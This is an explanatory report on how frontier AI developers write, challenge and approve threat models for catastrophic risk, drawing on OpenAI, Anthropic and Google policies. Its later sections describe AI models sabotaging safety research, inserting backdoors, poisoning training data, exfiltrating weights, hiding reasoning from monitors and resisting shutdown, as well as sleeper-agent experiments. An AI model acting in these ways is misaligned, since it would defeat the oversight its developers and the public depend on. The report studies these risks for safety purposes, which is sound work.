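# Internal challenge and sign-off of threat models inside frontier AI developers

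## What a threat model is and when a developer can review it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a new model, they test whether it could help someone cause a disaster, for example by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, or could cause one on its own. Company employees decide beforehand what to test for, and the people who check their decisions often work for the company too. Internal challenge is the critical examination of an assessment by colleagues who did not write it. Sign-off is the formal decision to accept the assessment, or to go ahead with a model based on it.

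A threat model is an explicit account of how an AI model could lead to serious harm. It covers who would act, what steps they would take, which capabilities they would need from the model, and what obstacles they would face. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the research organisation METR, defines threat models more briefly as "plausible pathways through which frontier systems may result in catastrophic harm".

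In the biological threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the actor is a "novice", someone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company has promised further analysis or stronger protection. In this case, it is meaningful help to the novice compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluation is a test or study of whether a model has a capability or tendency in the threat model, such as the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. Safeguards are measures that make the harm less likely, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, restricting access, and guarding the model's weights (the numerical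 parameters that a thief would need to run a copy). Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contains the company's own rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; it released the first version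 in September 2023 and a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers its Gemini models. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

### Five decisions

An assessment involves five decisions, made in order: which harms to consider, how each could happen, which capabilities would signal it, what the test results mean, and whether to proceed. No developer uses exactly this list, although Google's process, which runs from risk identification to risk acceptance, is close. In practice teams return to earlier decisions, and Google repeats its process on different versions of a model, before and after release. Still, teams make each decision largely on the assumption that the earlier ones were right, and a reviewer can dispute something different at each.

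OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt evaluations that closely track the risk. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must not already be possible to cause the harm in the same way without frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Based on these criteria, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats into a category for further research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

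A reviewer might object that these criteria leave out harms that build up slowly or that nobody yet knows how to measure. Google does keep "harmful manipulation" among its risk domains, though it calls the work exploratory. OpenAI itself lists harmful manipulation in its Governance Framework, where the bar for severe harm is far lower (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident). It argues there that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than evaluations before release. That may be right, but it rests on a judgement about how the harm would unfold, which a colleague who studies influence operations might well contest.

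The next decision is which actors and routes to include. OpenAI separates a malicious user, who uses the model to cause harm, from a misaligned model, which causes harm autonomously. Analysts include some people or behaviours within each group and set others aside. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy's 2026 rewrite as bringing insider threats within the security requirements. Google considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against insider misuse of the dangerous capabilities on its list. A reviewer who knows how many employees can reach the weights could dispute any of these positions, and no test of the model's knowledge of biology or hacking would settle the dispute.

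Anthropic treats the completeness of its threat model as something it has to argue for. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic account of threat models, evidence, safeguards and overall risk, bases its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this separately gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

Then the developer has to say which capabilities would signal the danger. Google looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths, and sets its thresholds there. Deriving thresholds is specialist work, and a reviewer could dispute both the level and the wording. For example, Anthropic had described one threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of AI progress into one. After publication, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling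 the rate of progress in AI capabilities or merely doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a very different threshold if twice the research effort yields less than twice the progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress. A month later it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", so a developer can evidently improve the fit between a threat and its threshold after the policy is in force.

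Test results come next, and they usually need interpretation. An evaluation can underestimate a model if the testers do not try hard enough to draw out its abilities, so OpenAI regards any single attempt as a lower bound. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A reviewer could test that judgement by asking for the evaluation to be run again with more effort.

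Even careful testing can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. OpenAI instead reported the uncertainty as its finding for Astra, then an upcoming model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" cyber capabilities at its highest threshold. Which conclusion to adopt when the evidence is inconclusive is one of the most consequential things a reviewer can argue about at this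 stage.

The remaining decision is whether to proceed. A reviewer can question how well the safeguards work and what the company has weighed against the residual risk. Google may take into account that another company's public model has the same capability and weaker protection, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment under certain conditions, including that it publicly acknowledges the change. A reviewer who accepts every test result could still think that a competitor's weaker protection is a poor reason to be less strict. Companies may also face this decision more than once per model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (sandboxed research, use by employees, and wider release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

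### Why an early mistake is hard to see later

Google designs its "early warning evaluations" to test the specific scenarios that its threat modelling has identified. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to those scenarios. That inference is sound for the scenarios Google has identified, but it does not cover any that the threat modelling missed.

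Suppose a company's threat model covers an amateur who wants to make a known pathogen but omits a trained virologist who wants to alter one. (In practice, OpenAI covers experts under its higher biological threshold.) The testers ask the questions an amateur would ask, find that the AI model adds little to what a search engine offers, and write a reassuring report. Every result in it may be correct, but the results are evidence about the virologist only if the two threats draw on the same capabilities.

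The omission then carries through the later steps. Under its framework, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a harm could occur in a given deployment, matches safeguards to each, and assesses the residual risk. A route that nobody identified gets no safeguard of its own and adds nothing to that assessment. The manager who reads the finished report will find a conclusion supported by tests and no sign that an actor was left out.

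Developers have ways to catch such gaps. Google continues to look for new risk domains and tries to learn from incidents after release, and OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. But a developer can learn from an incident only after it has happened. A question about virologists takes far less work to answer if a reviewer asks it while the tests are still being designed.

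### What a reviewer has the power to do

Companies use "review" for at least four different powers. A reviewer who can comment may point out an error, but the person in charge is free to ignore it. A reviewer who can recommend makes a formal proposal, which the decision-maker may reject. When a reviewer has the power to approve, the work should not go forward without their approval. A reviewer who can stop the work may halt or reverse a decision that others have already made.

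All four appear at OpenAI. Outside experts may give an opinion on the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations on deployment. The chief executive or a designee accepts the residual risk and approves the release, and the board may reverse that decision. The SAG also "reviews and approves" threat models, which gives it more power over them than over deployment. How much more is hard to tell, because OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and the company does not exempt threat models from that rule.

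A reviewer's influence depends on more than formal power. A specialist who can only comment may still change what the company tests if they see the threat model in draft. The board can stop a launch, but it may never learn that anything in the threat model was open to question.

### Red-teaming is a different exercise

In AI safety, "red-teaming" usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which is easy to confuse with challenging a threat model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of red-teaming. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the collective findings of its bug bounty programme, in which hundreds of outsiders look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. It targeted the classifiers that guard against help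 with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties the company ran between April and September, and marked the goal as complete in October.

That is a demanding test of a safeguard, but it starts from an earlier decision that chemical and biological weapons are the harms to guard against and that attackers would use jailbreaks to pursue them. However many jailbreaks the system finds, Anthropic will not learn from them whether some other harm also needed a classifier. Challenging the threat model means questioning that earlier decision, including the choice of harms, the list of actors and the assumed obstacles. An attack that succeeds by a route nobody had considered is a reason to reopen the threat model, provided someone tells the people who maintain it.

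### What the published rules cover

Reviewing a threat model means asking, ideally before anyone has built the tests, whether the company is looking for the right things. This differs from approving a finished assessment, which requires judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The published rules mostly concern approval. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies it compared and conditions for halting deployment plans in nine, but its list of nine common elements has no entry for the review of threat models.

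Google, for example, requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the residual risk acceptable before external release, but names nobody who must agree to the scenarios behind the tests. OpenAI's Governance Framework names nobody either. These omissions are weak evidence about actual practice, because companies may well hold reviews that they do not describe in public.

The clearest exception is the SAG's approval of threat models under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes this approval in one sentence, without specifying what standard the group applies, what happens if it refuses, or whether it must approve a threat model before the evaluations are built. Anyone who reviews an amendment to a framework also indirectly reviews part of the threat modelling, because the frameworks include the thresholds. At OpenAI, the SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes, and at Google,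 "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the updated version.

Anthropic's Risk Reports include threat models alongside evidence, mitigations and risk analysis, according to thezvi's summary of the policy, so whoever reviews a report can also review the threat model. The reviewer can still object that it leaves out an actor, but by then the assessment is finished, and its evidence comes from tests that the company designed without that actor in mind.

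## Specialist review before the tests are written

Companies have published little about who writes their threat models and even less about who reviews the drafts. Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in 2024, while still working out how to apply the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two research groups did the threat modelling: the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous capabilities, and Alignment Science, which studies whether models might deceive people or pursue goals of their own. They worked with specialists in the relevant fields to determine which capabilities would require a stricter set of protections, known as ASL-3. They also helped the engineers building those protections target the right risks, and looked for capabilities that ASL-3 would be too weak to handle.

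The same two groups helped to build the evaluations, which is useful because someone who wrote the scenario can tell when a test no longer matches it. Anthropic found quick rounds of revision with specialists especially useful, because the specialists noticed when a test was poorly calibrated or had little to do with the threat. But a team that leaves an actor out of the threat model will probably leave it out of the tests too.

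Anthropic also found that experts disagreed about which risks to prioritise and how new capabilities might cause harm, even for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which people have studied for decades. It responded by talking to experts from many sub-fields. That is sensible, but the drafters must still choose among conflicting advice, so their own judgement matters even when the specialists know more.

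Outsiders can occasionally learn who wrote an assessment and who checked it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) signed a trial report on the risk that Anthropic's models would act harmfully on their own initiative, and named Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as internal reviewers. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the four authors finished their main draft on 20 August and edited it after hearing from the internal reviewers and from METR. The edits clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. By then the authors were describing evidence they already had, so a reviewer could improve the argument more easily than change what Anthropic had tested.

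OpenAI is less specific about who drafts its threat models. In the Preparedness Framework, "we" develop the threat models and "our team" develops or adopts the evaluations. Its Preparedness team, which is responsible for severe risks, presumably does most of this work, but the company does not name the drafters. They draw on information from teams across the company and from external experts. When deciding which risks to consider, OpenAI may also take advice from academics, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group then approves the threat models.

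Specialists have a clearer role in OpenAI's tests, since domain experts developed the biological evaluations. For routine use, OpenAI relies on automated tests with pass marks set in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the current version, describes expert-led "deep dives" that check whether the automated tests "are measuring the right things". A deep dive could well expose a poor match between test and threat, but only once the test exists. A biologist assigned to write questions for a novice may never get to ask whether novices are the right people to worry about.

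Google has published the most explicit method for turning a threat model into a threshold, which it sets at the minimal set of capabilities that a path to harm requires. For example, its analysts might decide that an attacker would need a model's help with planning, writing code and avoiding detection. If a specialist points out that criminals already sell good tools for avoiding detection, the set shrinks to two capabilities. A weaker model then crosses the threshold, so Google's protections may take effect earlier. If the specialist instead finds an obstacle that the analysts had missed, the set grows.

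Only someone who knows the scenarios can make that kind of correction. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats depends on how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources in certain "reference scenarios", compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not describe those scenarios in the framework. Google draws on internal expertise and external research, but an outside biologist who reads the threshold cannot tell which obstacles Google assumed.

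### Choosing which risks to model

The company has to decide that a risk deserves a scenario before anyone can correct that scenario. OpenAI uses five criteria, which it labels "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", and credits Meta's framework as an influence on them. A risk must meet all five, so someone who wants to add a category has to argue successfully for each criterion, and a successful argument against any one of them is enough to remove a category.

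The requirement that a risk be measurable is the most awkward, because it depends on how good the tests are, not necessarily on how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI partly compensates with its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. One is autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, gather resources and resist shutdown without human help. OpenAI considered the threat model for this too immature for a tracked category and promised to develop it further. The SAG receives periodic reviews of these categories and can recommend changes, so a neglected risk can still return to the main process.

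Persuasion has no such route, because OpenAI did not make it a Research Category when it removed it in April 2025. OpenAI assigned part of the problem to its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave) and said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. It explained that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit its five criteria. It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one.

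A specialist would need to know which criterion decided the matter. If it was severity, the question is whether persuasion could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths. If it was the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, the question is whether a misled population can recover in time. An expert on election interference might concede the point about deaths but strongly dispute the one about recovery.

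Google seems to hold a similar view of the harm but reached a different decision about whether to test for it. Its exploratory threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. Google thinks such harms would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against them. It cites both points as reasons to avoid very costly security, but not as reasons to drop the category.

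Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI handles a change of this kind much like a deployment, in that the SAG makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Strictly, that rule covers amendments to version 2, and OpenAI removed persuasion when it adopted that version. In the announcement, OpenAI thanked "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers" for their contributions, but did not report what the SAG had recommended or whether anyone who investigates influence operations had objected.

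Dropping a category also removes later chances to object. Once persuasion was no longer a tracked category, the SAG had no regular occasion under the framework to discuss it. Somebody may notice that a threshold is too high when the next test results come in, but a dropped category may have no test results, which is a good reason to consult specialists before the decision.

Companies categorise nuclear risks differently. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks in a Research Category, while Google keeps chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological risks from its main risk analysis in February 2026, reasoning that access to materials limits an attacker more than knowledge does, so an AI model would help less than it would with chemical or biological weapons. It added that it was working with the US Department of Energy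 on whether it was modelling nuclear risks adequately. One merit of Anthropic's reasoning is that a nuclear specialist can easily challenge it, by judging whether materials really are the main obstacle and whether a model could help someone get around it.

### How Anthropic justifies its list

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic set out criteria for choosing among threats. It looks for a combination of large potential damage and high likelihood, which it sometimes estimates roughly as expected damage (the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms). AI must clearly add to the existing risk. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be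 warning signs in time to react.

These criteria involve more judgement than OpenAI's, since a threat can do poorly on one and still make the list. Anthropic chose four:

| Threat model in February 2026 | Main reasons for giving it priority |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside a powerful organisation | Could greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe; offers early practice with problems that will get harder |
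| Automated research and development | Anthropic's "best working guess" at the likeliest route to a global transformation |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Even a modest increase in risk matters; defence is difficult and warning signs may be absent |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Unlikely, but the damage could be exceptionally large |

Anthropic's reasoning is specific enough to argue with. For example, it prioritizes biological weapons over chemical ones because it thinks a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, giving the authorities chances to intervene. A chemical weapons expert could test that assumption against past cases. On automated research, Anthropic did not publish its staff's competing estimates, but it did admit that they had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

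Cyberattacks are not among the four, although OpenAI and Google both track them. Anthropic gave part of its reasoning when it compared biological weapons with hacking. It finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted defences outweighing AI-assisted biological attacks, but thinks cyber defence is different. A security specialist might reply that defenders need time to repair old systems, and attackers can strike before the repairs are finished. The dispute is partly about how fast hospitals and water companies install updates, and Anthropic's own researchers may not be the best people to settle it.

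Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It again covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, so the list of threats changed much less than their ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security lessons, counts four threat models and notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of them. Anthropic moved misalignment from "very low" to "low" and raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

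The company's doubts about automated research bear more directly on its threat models than the classifier gap does, since that gap was a failure to protect against a threat already on the list. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A company in that position needs new tests and has to return to the threat model to decide what they should measure.

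### How one correction changes the test

Anthropic found in 2024 that putting numbers on threat models helped it decide which scenarios and capabilities mattered most. It has not published a worked calculation like the one below, and all the numbers here are invented for illustration.

In a hypothetical threat model, a small group must complete five stages to cause some serious harm: planning, supply, assembly, refinement and use. The drafters estimate the chance that the group completes each stage without AI, given that it has completed the previous ones, and multiply the five figures to get the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. A reviewer who has done similar work then objects to the figure for refinement. The drafters thought this stage was fairly routine and gave it a 40% chance of success, but the reviewer has watched many trained people fail at it and suggests 5%.

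| Stage | Drafters' estimate | After the correction | Most that AI could multiply the total by improving this stage (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Supply | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| Assembly | 10% | 10% | 10 times |
| Refinement | 40% | 5% | 20 times |
| Use | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| **Whole attempt** | **0.8%** | **0.1%** | |

The correction lowers the total from 0.8% to 0.1%, but it also changes where an AI model could do the most damage. Because the chances are multiplied together, doubling the chance at any one stage doubles the total. No chance can exceed 100%, so a stage that already succeeds 40% of the time can become at most two and a half times as likely to succeed, while one that succeeds 5% of the time can become up to twenty times as likely. On the drafters' figures, the obvious test to build was one that measured help with assembly.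 After the correction, refinement has the most room for improvement, and the company has no test for it.

Suppose a new AI model raises the chance of completing assembly from 10% to 40%. The assembly test detects this, and the company calculates that the total has risen from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the same model also raises refinement from 5% to 20%, the true figure is 1.6%, four times what the company believes. Running the assembly test again more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because the test was accurate.

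The drafters and the reviewer might both be right, however. If each attempt at refinement has a 5% chance of success, and the group can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They would then be disagreeing about how many attempts the group could make before running out of money or attracting attention. A former investigator might answer that question about obstacles better than a scientist. The disagreement also suggests a different evaluation, which would measure whether the model reduces the number of attempts needed.

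Real estimates are much harder to make, because people who are good at one stage are often good at the next, and nobody has reliable figures for events that have rarely or never happened. Anthropic describes an attack with a novel weapon as a series of steps, each plausible but together highly unlikely, and does not give a probability for each. Leaving these out may be wise, since precise figures would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But without even rough figures, a reviewer cannot easily show that the drafters have focused on the wrong step.

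### When the tests come before the threat model

In February 2026 Anthropic was already testing whether its models could help develop novel biological weapons, but it acknowledged that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of which kinds of help would matter most. The tests gave only a general indication of risk, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 were mixed.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote questions about engineering harmless biological agents, on which the model scored 0.603 and people with doctorates scored 0.14. Anthropic called this a weak signal because it was unclear how the score related to the threshold. In a trial designed by the consultancy Deloitte, PhD-level experts tried to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their attempts averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considered enough to rule out the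 danger. In a third trial, experts wrote reports on new biological workflows. Some reports worried some of the specialist judges, but none worried every judge.

Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet provide the kind of help it feared. That may well have been correct, but how reassuring the virus trial is depends on what stops people from making novel weapons. The high score on creative questions deserves more attention if the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas, while the critical failures are more reassuring if it is getting the details right in the laboratory. The outside specialists could write good tests of each ability, but Anthropic still needed a threat model to decide which ability mattered.

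Later in 2026 Anthropic made the threat more specific. In the February report, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the obstacle. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to enable this team to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The company also lowered the scale of harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

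The older wording suggests a fairly simple experiment that compares the work of experts given the model with the work of experts given only ordinary tools. The newer wording calls for comparing a team that has the model with a team that has one of the rare specialists. That would be a better test of the threat, but much harder to run, because there are so few of these specialists and even fewer could spare the time. Anthropic does not prescribe an experiment, and says it cannot yet give highly specific details of the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

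The change is a good example of a threat model becoming clearer about its main obstacle, but it is weaker evidence that specialist review worked. Anthropic's stated aim, to track the threat more closely, is equally consistent with a specialist objecting and with the drafters changing their own minds. System cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with each new model, aren't the natural place to find out which happened, because the company uses them mainly to report on capabilities. It explains in its Risk Reports how those capabilities fit with its threat models and safeguards.

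### What specialists may miss

Specialists can share the drafters' blind spots. For example, Anthropic's comparison with history is a sensible guard against far-fetched scenarios, but terrorism experts have learned from the same history. If AI makes a previously rare attack much easier, both groups may discount it because it has been rare. Adding experts with the same training would make everyone more confident in the threat model without necessarily improving it.

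The choice of people matters even within one company. For the February report, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff, deliberately including infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as researchers, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought it could. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These were more modest than the estimates in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on the heaviest users. The comparison is rough because the model had also changed, but a newer model would normally produce higher estimates. The choice of people can presumably affect answers about bioterrorism too, if it can affect what staff say about their own daily work.

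The relevant experts on automated AI research are often the people building the models. Google may use information about its own research progress to judge whether it is near the threshold, since it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into such research than it does. Its researchers know the work best, but their careers depend on it, and they may be slow to see a danger in something that speeds up their projects.

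OpenAI notes that the outside specialists who advise the SAG need not be experts in AI. A virologist with no stake in AI is less likely to accept the company's assumptions about who would attack and how, but may misjudge what AI models can do. Consulting such a specialist is optional, though, and the opinion concerns evidence for a deployment decision, so it will usually come after the tests have been built. OpenAI also gathers outside information while drafting its threat models, but it doesn't say whether the people who provide it see the finished threat models.

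Secrecy limits who can review a threat model. A detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe could help someone cause one, so companies have good reason to restrict it. The public version of Anthropic's February report lists eight variants of the threat from known chemical and biological weapons, but the seventh is entirely redacted. An outside specialist who hasn't seen that variant can't point out that it is impossible or that it deserves far more attention. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of test results and the SAG's recommendation, but the summary can omit highly sensitive information.

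Published reports are therefore only a partial check on the drafters. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy, the research organisation GovAI welcomed Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed in August, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Someone with access to the unredacted threat model can check that assumption. For the most sensitive scenarios, access may be limited to a handful of employees and a few cleared outsiders, some of whom may have helped write the scenarios.

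## Internal teams that argue against the assessment

The job of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is to look for reasons the company's assessments of misalignment might be wrong. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, previously worked on the theory of alignment at the research institute MIRI, according to AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

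Hubinger described the work in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. He called the employees who run evaluations and build safeguards the first line of defence, and his own team the second, because it examines their work and "looks for holes". Under the Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, Anthropic wrote a report on a model's capabilities whenever it ran new evaluations, and a report on safeguards whenever the results called for one. It had promised to ask internal teams for feedback on both before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the policy, decided what to do. Hubinger's team was responsible for that review. It could tell the chief executive and the RSO that a report was wrong, but he described no power to stop them from going ahead.

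The review also came after the tests. Hubinger started the team with a broader purpose. Others would run the required evaluations, and his team would ask whether the evaluations and commitments were enough to deal with the risks. That question extends to the threat models, but the requirement he described in his talk applies only to the reports.

Hubinger's team also experiments on "model organisms", AI models built with a known flaw so that the team can study it, much as biologists study diseased mice to understand a disease in people. In the "sleeper agents" work, he and his colleagues trained models to insert security holes into code when the date appeared to be the following year. Safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. Hubinger sees two uses for such models. If Anthropic argues that an AI system is safe, the team can test the argument on a model it knows to be unsafe. If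 nobody can make a convincing argument for safety, the models provide concrete evidence that the company should pause or take some other drastic step. Colleagues will find a working counterexample harder to dismiss than a doubt, but the team can only build flaws that someone has thought of.

### The pilot sabotage report

The team's best-documented review concerned Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had already released. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner, Roger and Karnofsky announced on 28 October 2025 that they had assessed the risk of sabotage by the model. The assessment was practice for a requirement that did not yet apply. Once a model passed a certain capability threshold, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. Anthropic published the report with the internal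 review, by Ziegler and Hubinger, and an external review by METR.

Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded threats in which people deliberately cause the harm. It considered nine sabotage routes and estimated for each how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest action would be, and how much protection the company had.

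| Route to catastrophe | How often the model must misbehave | Difficulty of the hardest action | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Low | High | Moderate |
| Hiding backdoors in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
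| Leaking the company's information | Low | Low | Weak |
| Copying model weights to an outside server and operating there | Low | High | Strong |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Moderate |

The authors relied largely on three general claims to argue against these routes. They said that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

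The estimates in the table show where each claim helps. A model would need to keep the same bad goal across many separate conversations to do safety research badly often enough to matter, and the claim about goals makes that unlikely. Sabotaging a well-chosen experiment would take skill and concealment, and the other two claims cast doubt on the model's capacity for both.

A model with access to internal documents could leak them online in a few steps, without persistence or skill. The authors rated their monitoring as weak protection against this. In a small test, Opus 4 came across apparent wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer in 11 scenarios, each run ten times, and leaked nothing. The authors still considered leaking the route they were least able to rule out, though also the one furthest from direct catastrophe.

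They thought the nine routes were representative enough that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance overall, but they explicitly declined to argue that "our limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient". Anthropic's later claim that its threat modelling is sufficient goes further, since a single serious omission would count against it.

### What the reviewers saw and how the authors replied

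The internal reviewers, like Anthropic's technical staff more generally, could read everything that the company later redacted from the public version. The reviewers also had evidence that did not appear in the report. They already knew some of the material because their team had earlier written its own report on the evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Bowman recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had checked every fact, done its own analysis of many of the results and, in effect, written a critique.

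Bowman and colleagues revised the report over "multiple rounds" with both sets of reviewers, but do not say how many. Ziegler and Hubinger endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low, but doubted some of the argument and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. According to Bowman, they also disagreed with some of the authors' framings.

The authors largely agreed with the two reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more discussion and time could have settled some of the disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting. A rule requiring consensus would arguably be suspect here, because if authors and critics must agree before either can publish, they have an incentive to weaken both documents.

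In an appendix, the authors listed ten projects that would strengthen their case, which they had identified while compiling the report. They did not link these to particular objections from the reviewers. One project was to monitor most internal use of the models automatically. If the monitor could also interrupt a model in rare cases, they thought it might reduce the risk more than tenfold. Another was to make monitoring tools easy to add to experimental agents, which could cut the risk by as much as half. The authors already considered the risk very low, but a critic could fairly ask why Anthropic had not yet made such large reductions.

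The authors also reported that the drafting and the two reviews had led them to "substantially revise our threat models". This is the most important statement in the announcement about whether internal challenge affects the threat models, but the authors did not say there which threat models had changed, or whether a given change came from the internal team, from METR or from their own second thoughts. Their other, more specific example was that the process supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, which were intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

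### A mistake that an outsider's question exposed

That change in training followed from an error about Opus 4. The model can write out its reasoning before answering, and Anthropic partly relied on this text to argue that it would notice a model planning sabotage. The argument is weaker if training has penalised the model for writing down harmful thoughts, because the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them.

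METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model's reasoning had received no such penalties. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts that Anthropic first described the training pressure on the reasoning as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic blamed "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only through METR's questions, and it moved away from this kind of training in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

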